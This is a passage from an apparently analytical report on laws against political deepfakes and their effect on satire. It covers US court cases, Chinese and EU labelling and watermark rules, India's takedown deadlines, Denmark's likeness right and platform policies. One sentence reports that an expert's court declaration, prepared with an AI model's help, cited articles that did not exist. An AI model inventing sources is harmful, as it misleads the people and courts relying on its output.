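The Montana case was about printed mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee that used AI-generated images to attack legislators' voting records. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, coordinates its advertising. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes an image of a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, which criticised a vote to raise fuel taxes. Others showed legislators with pride flags and badges with their preferred pronouns. Candidates and their allies filed three complaints. One of Bartel's lawyers called the state's legislators "the biggest crybabies in the nation", according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

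Montana's 2025 law applies for 60 days before voting. It covers AI content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, but allows such content if it carries a specified disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law also exempts satire and parody.

Christopher Gallus, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, decided the day before a court hearing in August 2026 that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. The plaintiffs' lawyers explained his reasoning in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) and accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling. His decision can support either side, because it shows that the satire exemption could work,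 but only after the complaints had stayed open for months and Bartel had gone to federal court. One of Bartel's lawyers pointed out in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* that the concession covered only those three complaints, not anything Bartel might send next.

On 16 September Judge Susan Watters barred the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that she found their fear of enforcement legitimate because of the earlier complaints and the commissioner's actions. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on the conservative site PJ Media, attributes the order to concerns about viewpoint discrimination, which is consistent with the law's focus on intent to injure a reputation. The ruling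 is provisional and does not protect other campaigns.

The Montana case matters for the many states that require a disclosure instead of banning deepfakes. Montana's law let people publish deepfakes if they added a notice, but Watters still thought it was probably unconstitutional. Disclosure rules that apply equally to flattering and hostile fakes may do better in court because they don't discriminate by viewpoint.

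### Why Minnesota's law still stands

Minnesota banned election deepfakes in 2023. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while a case continues. A district judge refused in January 2025. She found that Kohls could not seek the order because no reasonable person would mistake a video labelled as parody for a real one, although California's lawyers had argued nearly the opposite about the same video.

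Franson appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reported that the judges accepted her right to challenge the law. They still upheld the refusal because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for the order. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quoted Chief Judge Steven Colloton's view that the delay undercut the usual "sense of urgency".

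Minnesota can therefore enforce its ban while the case proceeds, including against other people, and candidates in the state can use it. But the decision is not evidence that the ban is constitutional. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the same court, the Eighth Circuit, applied strict scrutiny to a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions and struck it down, which suggests the ban may be vulnerable. Minnesota can argue that a forged recording deceives people in a way that a false sentence in a leaflet does not. X has also sued over the ban, partly on Section 230 grounds.

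### The states' case: fraud, speed and weak corrections

The states' best argument is that forging a recording is different from expressing an opinion. California stressed that AB 2839 applied only to material that passed for an authentic record of events. A critic who believes a governor is corrupt can say so, draw it or act it out without fabricating a confession. Unlike an ordinary lie, a forgery also provides false evidence for its claim. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group that supported California in court, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further.

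Mendez is right that fraud requires reliance and injury under existing law, but that requirement fits elections badly. A person tricked into buying worthless shares can show a loss, but a voter who changed sides because of a fake cannot prove what would have happened otherwise, and neither can the losing candidate. If judges require such proof, a state can almost never treat an election forgery as fraud, however many people believed it.

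The states' argument about speed relies on cases such as the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, which California's legislature cited and Mendez accepted as a real example of harm. Experts for California and Hawaii testified that deepfakes are "sticky" (they stay in people's minds) and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. As with South Korea's 90-day ban, this argument fits the last days of a campaign much better than the 120 days of AB 2839 or the nine months of Act 191.

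The experts in Hawaii disagreed most about corrections. The plaintiffs' expert said that written misinformation also spreads fast and persists, so deepfakes are not a special case. He added that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces the spread of false posts, and that teaching people to judge media would probably work better than a ban. The state's expert agreed that people with better media skills are more likely to spot a political deepfake, but said that teaching the whole electorate would take more resources. Park responded by citing a Supreme Court rule that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

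Park's conclusion depends heavily on Hawaii having the burden of proof. She found that corrections appeared to be a workable alternative and that Hawaii had not proved otherwise, which is different from finding that corrections stop deepfakes. Media education takes years, and it would do little for someone who hears a forged call the evening before a vote. A state with better evidence and a shorter restricted period could present a stronger case. In the Minnesota case, the state's misinformation expert, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, submitted a declaration that cited articles that did not exist. He had used an AI model to help prepare it, and the judge excluded it.

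### The appeals and the federal government

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The plaintiffs filed theirs in March. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the plaintiffs defend the Section 230 ruling on AB 2655 and, as a second argument, challenge the law under the First Amendment. They also argue that the law pushes platforms such as Rumble, a video site, to remove too much content. The appeal was still undecided in late March, when Cahill announced X's brief.

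The Ninth Circuit covers California, Hawaii and Montana, so its reasoning will bind the judges who ruled against those states. A decision limited to Section 230 would settle what states in the circuit can demand of platforms but leave open how far states can restrict the people who post fakes.

In December 2025, an executive order from President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order is aimed mainly at rules for companies that develop AI, whereas most election deepfake laws apply to people who publish a fake. The plaintiffs in the cases described here were satirists, platforms, a state legislator and a political committee, not the Justice Department.

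### What a narrower law could cover

Mendez suggested three ways to narrow AB 2839. A legislature could cover only falsehoods that actually coerce, intimidate or interfere with voters. It could cover only falsehoods about checkable voting facts, such as the date and place. Or it could allow only candidates who have suffered real harm to sue.

**The false voting call** fits the second suggestion. A state could make it a crime to knowingly give voters a false date, place or method of voting to stop them from voting. The prosecutor would compare the date in the call with the official date, and would not have to prove that AI made the voice or that the call harmed the leader. The law would apply equally to leaflets, texts and human callers. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about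 voting procedures. This remark was not part of the ruling, but it is a strong sign that a carefully written law would survive.

The wording would still matter, because a law limited to dates and places might have missed the New Hampshire robocall, which gave no false date and only implied that people could not vote in both January and November. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring against people's right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because federal prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. A state offence that applies to one person acting alone would not require that proof.

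The false confession is harder to deal with quickly. The clip accuses a candidate of a specific crime, and its maker knows the candidate never said the words, so the candidate already has a strong defamation case. A special law could let only the depicted candidate sue, require proof that the maker knew the clip was false and that it caused harm, and accept an ordinary label as a defence. It would probably survive because it would add little to defamation law. But like a defamation suit, it would be too slow, because three weeks is too short for a trial and American courts rarely order people to take speech down before one.

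To act within those three weeks, a legislature has to go beyond defamation law, and then strict scrutiny applies. A ban limited to damaging fakes can be challenged as viewpoint discrimination, while a ban that also covers flattering fakes is less closely tied to the harm that justifies it. The safest option is for the state to add speech instead of removing it. The plaintiffs in Hawaii suggested a public body that tracks and flags deceptive content. Such a body could announce within a day that the confession was fake, without ordering anyone to delete it. But voters would have to trust the announcement, which would be difficult if the officials who made it answered to the leader in the clip.

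## Labels and watermarks

Governments that do not want to ban deepfakes often require a label instead, so the content stays online but viewers learn that AI made it. China has required labels on AI content since September 2025 and the European Union since August 2026. India has added a labelling requirement to its removal rules. The Chinese and European rules use much the same technology but apply to different people, and only the European rules make allowances for satire.

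### How labels work and how they get lost

The generator or the person posting can add a visible label, such as the words "AI generated" in the corner of a picture, or the platform can display one beside the post. A label inside a picture or video stays in the file when people share it, but anyone can crop the corner, trim the opening seconds of a video or cover the words. A label beside the post disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

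The simplest hidden label is metadata, a few lines of information attached to a file, like the date and camera model stored with a photograph. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with EU law, requires providers to sign this data digitally. The signature lets software detect changes to the data, but it can't prevent someone from deleting it. A screenshot of a picture is a new file with none of the original's metadata. Re-encoding a video, which many sites do automatically on upload, can also strip the metadata.

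An image watermark can be a pattern of pixel changes that are too small to see but that a matching detector can find. Text can carry a watermark too, as Masnick (2026) explains in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and the provider can tilt the choice slightly towards certain words. Software designed to detect this tilt can recognise it in a long enough passage. The code exempts very short text and accepts that detection may be less reliable for free text of a few hundred words, so a mock presidential speech might carry a usable watermark while a four-line verse would not.

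A watermark can survive a screenshot, because the screenshot copies most of the pixel pattern. Companies that sign the code promise, as far as technically feasible, to make their marks withstand screenshots, cropping, mirroring, compression, changes of file format, printing and scanning, and filming of a screen. Someone can try to remove a watermark by running the picture through another generator, which redraws it and may lose the pattern.

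The code also lists copying watermarks among the attacks that companies should test against. Someone who copies a watermark onto a genuine recording could make it test as AI-made. A leader filmed taking a bribe, for example, could use a copied watermark to discredit the footage.

The drafters concluded that no single technique was good enough, so the code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for pictures, audio and video. Signatories must also offer a free detection tool. Each tool now mainly recognises its own company's marks, so a fact-checker with a clip of unknown origin may have to try several, and finding no mark does not show that the clip is real. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Some detectors, including the one Lead Stories used on the Albanese video, look for traces of AI in content that carries no mark. The drafters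 judged that these detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard.

### China's rules for generators, users and platforms

The CAC, China's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. The English text is AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Article 4 requires visible labels on the output of generators that could confuse the public, including in files that users download. Article 5 requires metadata that identifies the content as AI-made, names the provider and gives the item a reference number.

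Under the compulsory national standard GB 45438-2025, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a label on a picture must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generated" or "synthetic". It must sit at an edge or corner, and the height of its text must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, that means letters at least 54 pixels high. In a video, the label must appear in the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds.

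For audio, the provider can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners know Morse code, so most won't understand the rhythm until they learn it, which would make it a poor safeguard against a cloned voice of a leader announcing a bank closure.

The standard does not require watermarks, and the rules only encourage them. A CAC official said in a Q&A, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, that this is because watermarks remain technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The Chinese system therefore depends heavily on metadata, which is the easiest mark to lose.

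Platforms make up for some of that weakness. Article 6 requires them to check the metadata of what users post and to put a notice around the content, in one of three strengths:

- If the metadata identify the content as AI-made, the platform must state that it is.
- If there are no such metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the platform must warn that it may be.
- If there are neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must flag the content as suspected.

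The platform then writes its own name and reference number into the file, along with a code of 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the finding. A screenshot of an AI picture would have no metadata but might still receive the "suspected" notice. This is an advantage over a system that relies on makers alone, although it also gives platforms a reason to flag genuine footage when they are unsure.

Article 10 requires users to declare AI content when they post it, and forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from supplying tools for doing so. Article 9 lets a provider give a user a copy without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it before publication. The provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

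The hidden label also makes it easier to identify a satirist. Its metadata include the provider's name and a reference number for the item, not the user's name. But the Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to verify users' identities, so a provider that keeps the right records could match the reference number to a person. The European code encourages companies to record the system's name and the time of creation without including privacy-sensitive information.

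The Chinese labelling measures have no exemption for satire, and a label does not make forbidden content legal. The CAC has since extended labelling beyond AI. On 12 May 2026, after a pilot with 12 platforms, including Douyin, it issued a policy on labels for short videos, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling* (2026). China Daily lists categories including fictional, AI-generated and reposted content, as well as "personal opinions". Videos that document real events do not need a label. Someone who complains about a minister on camera, without using AI, would probably have to label the video as opinion.

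### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must mark AI output in a machine-readable form (Article 50(2)), and deployers must disclose deepfakes in a way that people can notice without a tool (Article 50(4)). A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Political parties and public authorities are deployers, so the disclosure rule applies to a government that posts a deepfake of its opponents and to opponents who do the same.

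The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties. They do not bind courts, but national regulators are likely to follow them. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's examples include a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, because it could not mislead anyone. Content can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive. The test is how it would appear to the audience the maker could reasonably foresee, including children and older people who may be easier to fool.

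Private individuals are exempt from the labeling rule when they act in a personal capacity. The Commission's examples include a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. An earlier draft of the guidelines treated any deepfake that someone made publicly available as more than a personal matter. The final version protects people who joke about politicians from a fine, but it also means that a voter who posts a convincing fake of a candidate to a million people need not label it, as long as the voter acts without pay and on nobody's behalf.

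The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, so a satirist who lives on advertising income is a deployer. The rule also covers deployers outside the EU who can foresee that their work will reach it, including by posting it on the open internet. An American who makes parody videos for a living is therefore covered, at least on paper.

Platforms that only spread other people's content have no duties under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, and lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one way to do so. According to *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a commentary by the London law firm Slaughter and May, it could be difficult to decide who is liable when someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. China's rules leave less doubt, because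 platforms must look for signs of AI even if the marks are gone.

The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed only part of Article 50. Generators released from 2 August had to mark their output from the start, while those already on the market had until 2 December, a grace period that has now ended. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label.

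The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small firms the lower figure applies, so a satire company with a turnover of €100,000 could be fined at most €3,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including the politician depicted, can complain to the national regulator.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must label visibly | Providers, users who post, and platforms | Professional users of AI, including parties and governments |
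| Hidden label | Metadata compulsory, watermark encouraged | Machine-readable mark compulsory; the code requires signed metadata and a watermark |
| Platform's duty | Check posts and flag AI content, including suspected cases | None under the AI Act |
| Appearance | At an edge or corner; at least 5% of the shortest side; two seconds in video | Clear and noticeable at first exposure; the code requires the letters "AI" but no fixed size |
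| Satire | No exemption | A less intrusive notice for evident satire |

### The lighter rule for satire

Article 50 relaxes the disclosure duty for a deepfake that is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The maker must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission defines satirical works as those that use humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. Its example is an altered image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock the politician's policies.

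The word "evidently" means that viewers have to be able to recognise the satire, for example from its exaggeration, its style or where the maker published it. If they could be unsure, the ordinary rule applies. It also applies if the work is both informative and creative, so a fake news bulletin might need the full label even on a comedy channel.

Under the code of practice, an ordinary deepfake needs an icon with the letters "AI", normally embedded in the content, in a place such as the top right corner. In a video, the icon should reappear at regular intervals where possible, so that clips also carry it. For evident satire, the European Commission lets makers put the icon beside the picture or video instead of on it, or mention the use of AI in the description or credits. In a cinema or gallery, the notice can appear on the ticket or exhibition leaflet. Viewers must still be able to notice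 it without clicking anything, and no later than when they first see the deepfake. A notice only in the closing credits is hard to reconcile with that last condition, although the code gives end credits as an example.

American lawyers and judges disagreed over whether anyone could believe Kohls's Harris parody was real. In the EU, the answer would decide how prominent the AI notice had to be, not whether the video was legal. Whatever the answer, Kohls's label would not be enough, because it called the video a parody without mentioning AI.

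### What labels do to viewers

All these rules rely on viewers noticing a label, understanding it and judging the content differently. The Commission tested designs for its icon in several EU countries before publishing the code. According to the code, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear than those without. The code gives no sample size or effect size, and people may notice an icon without changing their minds about a politician.

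In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an AI expert had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people in the labelled groups believed the label, but it had no significant effect on how far they changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

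That result applies better to arguments than to forgeries. A good argument for paying athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it, but a recording of a leader admitting to a bribe is evidence only if it is real, so labeling it as fake ought to destroy its value. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on a similar case, each with fewer than 300 people. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or a moral failing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person, including some who said they believed the warning. Participants may have been partly responding to what they thought the task required. Voters' existing opinions of a leader could also make the effect weaker or stronger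 than in the laboratory.

Labels may also change how people judge the claims that accompany images, even when the images are unlabelled. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, surveyed over 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Participants found false claims less credible when a labelled AI image accompanied them, as lawmakers intend, but they also found true claims less credible. When labels were in use, participants were more inclined to believe false claims accompanied by real, unlabelled photographs.

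The last finding resembles what Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect in 2020. In their experiments, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without a warning. Neither study tested a political deepfake whose maker had removed the label. The missing label would probably make such a clip more believable too, especially in countries where viewers have learned to expect labels, but this is an inference from related cases.

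### Is a label the mild option?

A label is mild compared with a prison sentence for insult or a 90-day ban. Satirists usually reply that it ruins the joke, as Judge Mendez found when he rejected California's screen-filling disclaimer. That objection is strong against California's rule but much weaker against a small icon beside the picture, which leaves the joke intact. Even the label required by China's 5% rule takes up only a strip at the edge.

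However, if explicit words work better than a bare icon, the notice that interferes least with the joke is probably also the one that people are most likely to miss or misunderstand. This hardly matters for an obvious caricature, because few viewers need the notice, but it matters a great deal for realistic satire, where the same small notice has to preserve the joke and prevent deception. European rules allow a discreet notice only where the satire is evident. This is sensible, but satirists have to guess in advance whether a regulator will find their satire evident.

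A watermark leaves the joke unchanged, and on evident satire it is hard to see how it harms the audience. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, objects that a watermark reduces many different uses of AI to the single question of whether the maker used it at all, and gives people hostile to AI a way to attack honest users. He was writing mainly about text, after the AI company Anthropic began to watermark its models' writing. The code itself states that labels show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made true claims less credible, which supports Masnick's concern. A minister could respond to an accurate satirical video by pointing to the AI label instead of addressing the criticism.

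Masnick also argues that the fear of deepfakes was largely overhyped, and that the EU has therefore imposed these burdens for little benefit. They fall mostly on honest makers, because someone who wants to deceive voters has no reason to add a label and some reason to remove one.

The severity of a labelling rule also depends on what happens when the label is missing. A regulator who could not punish a satirist for mocking a leader might still punish them for a missing label. In China, where campaigns have removed large numbers of unlabelled items, officials hardly need this extra power. The risk is smaller in the EU because fines must be proportionate and private individuals are exempt, but politicians can still complain about professional satirists. Regulators there have had this power for only four months, so it is too early to know how they will use it.

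### The caricature and the false confession

In China, the text-to-image service would have to label the caricature of the leader as a crowned baby, even if the joke was obvious, because the national standard lists such services among those that need labels. The label would not stop a platform from removing the picture as mockery of a Chinese leader. In the EU, an amateur would not have to add a notice. A professional satirist probably wouldn't either, because a picture that could not mislead anyone is not a deepfake. The generator's provider would still have to put a hidden mark in the file. If the satirist instead made a realistic video of the leader crying like a baby in parliament, it would probably count as a deepfake, and a small notice beside it would be enough only if the satire was evident.

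If the maker of **the false confession** used a registered Chinese service, the clip would open with a label lasting at least two seconds, and its metadata would lead the platform to add a notice. The maker could remove the label by trimming the opening and the metadata by recording the rest from a screen. The platform would then have to detect traces of AI itself, and could only flag the clip as suspected AI content.

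In the EU, a campaign consultant who posted the clip without a label would break Article 50(4), and could not claim satire because the clip is not evidently a joke. A private supporter of the opposition who posted it would not break Article 50(4), though other laws, such as defamation, would still apply to both. The provider's watermark might survive, but someone would have to suspect the clip and run the right detector, which the AI Act does not require the platform to do. If the maker used an open-weight model at home, there might be no watermark. Any fine would probably come after the vote.

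## Removal on request

Under a removal rule, the person shown, a court or the government can ask a platform to take a fake down, whereas a labeled fake stays online. A leader who complains has to persuade the platform that the clip breaks a rule. A platform that receives an official order must comply or challenge it in court, and in India it has three hours to decide.

### India's three-hour rule

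Under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, a platform is not liable for its users' posts as long as it removes unlawful material once it knows about it, a protection known as safe harbour. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform "knows" only when it receives a court order or a government notice. The judges reasoned that companies would otherwise have to decide which of millions of complaints were justified.

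The government's IT Rules used to give platforms 36 hours to act on such an order. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 cut this to three hours, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). The deadline covers all unlawful content, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026), so it applies to hand-drawn cartoons as well as deepfakes.

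The amendments also define "synthetically generated information" as artificially made or altered sound and pictures that appear real and that viewers are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Such material must carry a prominent label. The final rules dropped a draft requirement for the label to fill 10% of the picture (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). The definition excludes routine good-faith editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses, but it has no exception for satire.

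People shown in a fake have a faster route, which is to complain to the platform. Platforms now have two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about intimate images or impersonation, which under the rules includes "artificially morphed images" of a person. Complainants, including ministers, don't need a court order.

Officials send their orders through SAHYOG, a portal that centralises removal notices, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS. X argued in court that the portal let officials avoid the safeguards in section 69A of the same Act, which lets India's central government block content on grounds such as national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's case in September 2025. The government keeps section 69A orders confidential, so a satirist may never learn why a post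 was blocked.

Singh reports that removal notices must now give reasons, but the three-hour deadline leaves platforms and users little chance to challenge a notice before the content comes down. A legal commentary from Chambers raises similar concerns about due process and whether platforms can comply.

### Satire of Indian leaders

Indian officials were blocking satire of the prime minister before the deadline changed. In February 2025, just after the US deported Indian migrants in shackles, the Tamil magazine group Vikatan published a cartoon of Narendra Modi in chains beside Donald Trump. Its website then became unavailable in India, although nobody could have mistaken the drawing for a photograph. In March the Madras High Court told the government to restore the site, but only if the magazine took the cartoon down while the case continued.

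Judges have also ordered the removal of AI satire. In September 2025 the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother appears to him in a dream and scolds him over his politics. The Patna High Court ordered the party to remove it from social media. The dream scene is a traditional satirical device, and few viewers would take it for a recording, though a party can also use words to accuse a leader of exploiting his mother's memory.

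Politicians can also ask the courts to protect their personality rights, which judges developed mainly to stop businesses from exploiting film stars. Pawan Kalyan, an actor and deputy chief minister of the state of Andhra Pradesh, sued in the Delhi High Court in December 2025, and the judge told platforms to treat his lawsuit as a complaint and act on it within a week. In a 2023 case about digital trading cards of cricketers, the same court had held that satire, parody and news may use a celebrity's name and image. That precedent helps a satirist whose case reaches a hearing, but a platform with two hours to answer a complaint is unlikely to look it up.

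An AI dance video from September 2026 shows how hard a removal decision can be. V.D. Satheesan, chief minister of the southern Indian state of Kerala, was facing criticism over restrictions on power use during an electricity shortage. An Instagram account posted a reel of him leading electricity board employees through a film dance. Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* reported that the reel passed five million views within hours and that later reports put the total above ten million. Satheesan joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal, then asked how the law should treat such creations.

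The reel was satire, because it mocked a government for dancing during power cuts, and its maker labelled it as AI-made entertainment. It did not ask for money or invent an endorsement. But it convincingly showed a real politician in a performance that never happened, which is close to the Indian definition of synthetic information. The satire depended on the reel's timing. A viewer who did not know about the power cuts, or who saw a copy without the caption, would see only a chief minister dancing with state employees.

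Satire and impersonation therefore overlap, and when a rule makes a platform choose between them, the outcome will often depend on who complains. A chief minister who was less amused by the reel could have reported it as a morphed image. The platform would then have had two hours to decide whether a joke about a state electricity board was satire or impersonation.

### Denmark's right to one's own likeness

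Denmark plans to give everyone, politicians included, a legal right against realistic digital imitations. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier draft had a start date of 1 July 2026.

That draft, the culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would add a section 73a to Danish copyright law. Nobody could make a realistic digitally generated imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements available to the public without that person's consent. This protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and cover foreigners, including foreign presidents. The publisher would have to prove consent. The section would carry no criminal penalty, but the person imitated could sue for compensation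 even if the publisher was only careless.

"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with a genuine depiction. According to the ministry's notes, an imitation with discreet fangs or elven ears might still be covered, while one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably would not be. A painted portrait is not covered. A clear notice that the imitation is artificial makes confusion less likely.

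Section 73a exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not apply to misinformation that could specifically and seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill keeps the exemption and a limit for dangerous misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

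The ministry accepts that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people. However, its list of interests that misinformation could endanger includes reputation as well as life, health, privacy and property. Most good political satire damages a reputation, so a judge who read "reputation" broadly could limit the exemption to harmless jokes. But the draft also requires judges to interpret the exemption in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the Strasbourg court protected the man with the Sarkozy placard.

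Stampe expects the line to be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told B.T. that she found this a serious intrusion, even if the video was labelled "satire" at the end or posted on a satire page. Her reaction is understandable, but her own bill would not always protect someone who felt this way.

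Platforms would often decide on removal before a judge does. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the right is meant to trigger the removal procedures in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers content that is illegal under national law. A platform that receives a valid notice under the Act must act promptly or risk liability, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. The platform must also give the user reasons and a way to appeal.

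Placing the right in copyright law has puzzled some lawyers. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) analyses whether a right over a person's body and voice belongs there. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* (2026) calls it a paradox that a property right serves human dignity. Cyprus has already adopted similar provisions, with an exception for satire. The choice of copyright law matters to satirists mainly because platforms already have fast, well-practised systems for handling copyright complaints.

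### The NO FAKES bill in the United States

The US Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over one's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reported. It still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt voted for it but raised free-speech concerns, according to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) by the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies.

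The NO FAKES Act would let people demand that platforms remove highly realistic computer-generated replicas of them. Because the bill treats this right as intellectual property, platforms could not rely on Section 230, the law that defeated California's removal rule. The 2025 version excluded replicas used in genuine news, commentary, criticism, satire or parody. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, describes these exclusions as carried over into the 2026 bill as introduced, but the committee amended the bill before the vote.

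The 2026 bill as introduced also adds counter-notices, which let users contest removals, and penalties for filing false notices. These matter more to a satirist than the exclusion does, because the exclusion helps only if the platform applies it correctly, while the penalties give a senator's office a reason to think before reporting a parody.

### What the platforms do by themselves

Platforms also remove depictions under their own policies. In March 2026 YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, journalists and candidates. Participants submit a government identity document and a video selfie, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The software scans uploads for AI-generated content that uses their faces. Participants can review each match and ask YouTube to remove it.

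Officials can therefore use the tool to request the removal of criticism, but YouTube decides whether to grant it. YouTube says in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that detection does not guarantee removal, and it promises to preserve parody and satire, even of world leaders. YouTube declined to tell Axios who had access, including whether President Trump did. Outsiders cannot check which officials use the tool or how often YouTube refuses them.

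The tool also lets a leader make more removal requests, because it lists parodies that staff once had to find themselves. Some AI companies offer their own opt-out lists, which apply before anyone makes the video.

In July 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped removing manipulated videos just for being misleading and began mainly labeling them instead. It still removes fakes that break its other rules, such as those on voter interference. The Oversight Board had recommended labels over removal, but Biometric Update's *Use of deepfakes to manipulate social media users grows* reported that in March 2026 the board told Meta to do better against deepfakes.

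X bans manipulated media that may deceive people and lead to harm, but exempts satire that does not cause significant confusion about what is real. The test is sensible but depends heavily on who applies it, since X's owner, Elon Musk, reposted the Harris parody without its label. TikTok's guidelines, rewritten in 2025, are stricter. They require labels on realistic AI content and forbid some realistic fakes of public figures even when labelled, such as fake political endorsements. TikTok could therefore remove a labelled joke in which a president endorses a rival, even if X allowed it.

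### Why platforms remove lawful satire

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a short deadline. Suppose a political scandal breaks one evening and a platform receives 1,800 complaints at once, each about a different post showing a politician. Sixty reviewers are on duty, and each needs 15 minutes per post to watch it, read the caption and check its source. Of these posts, 540 (30%) are lawful satire or criticism. The platform deletes any post it has not reviewed by the deadline.

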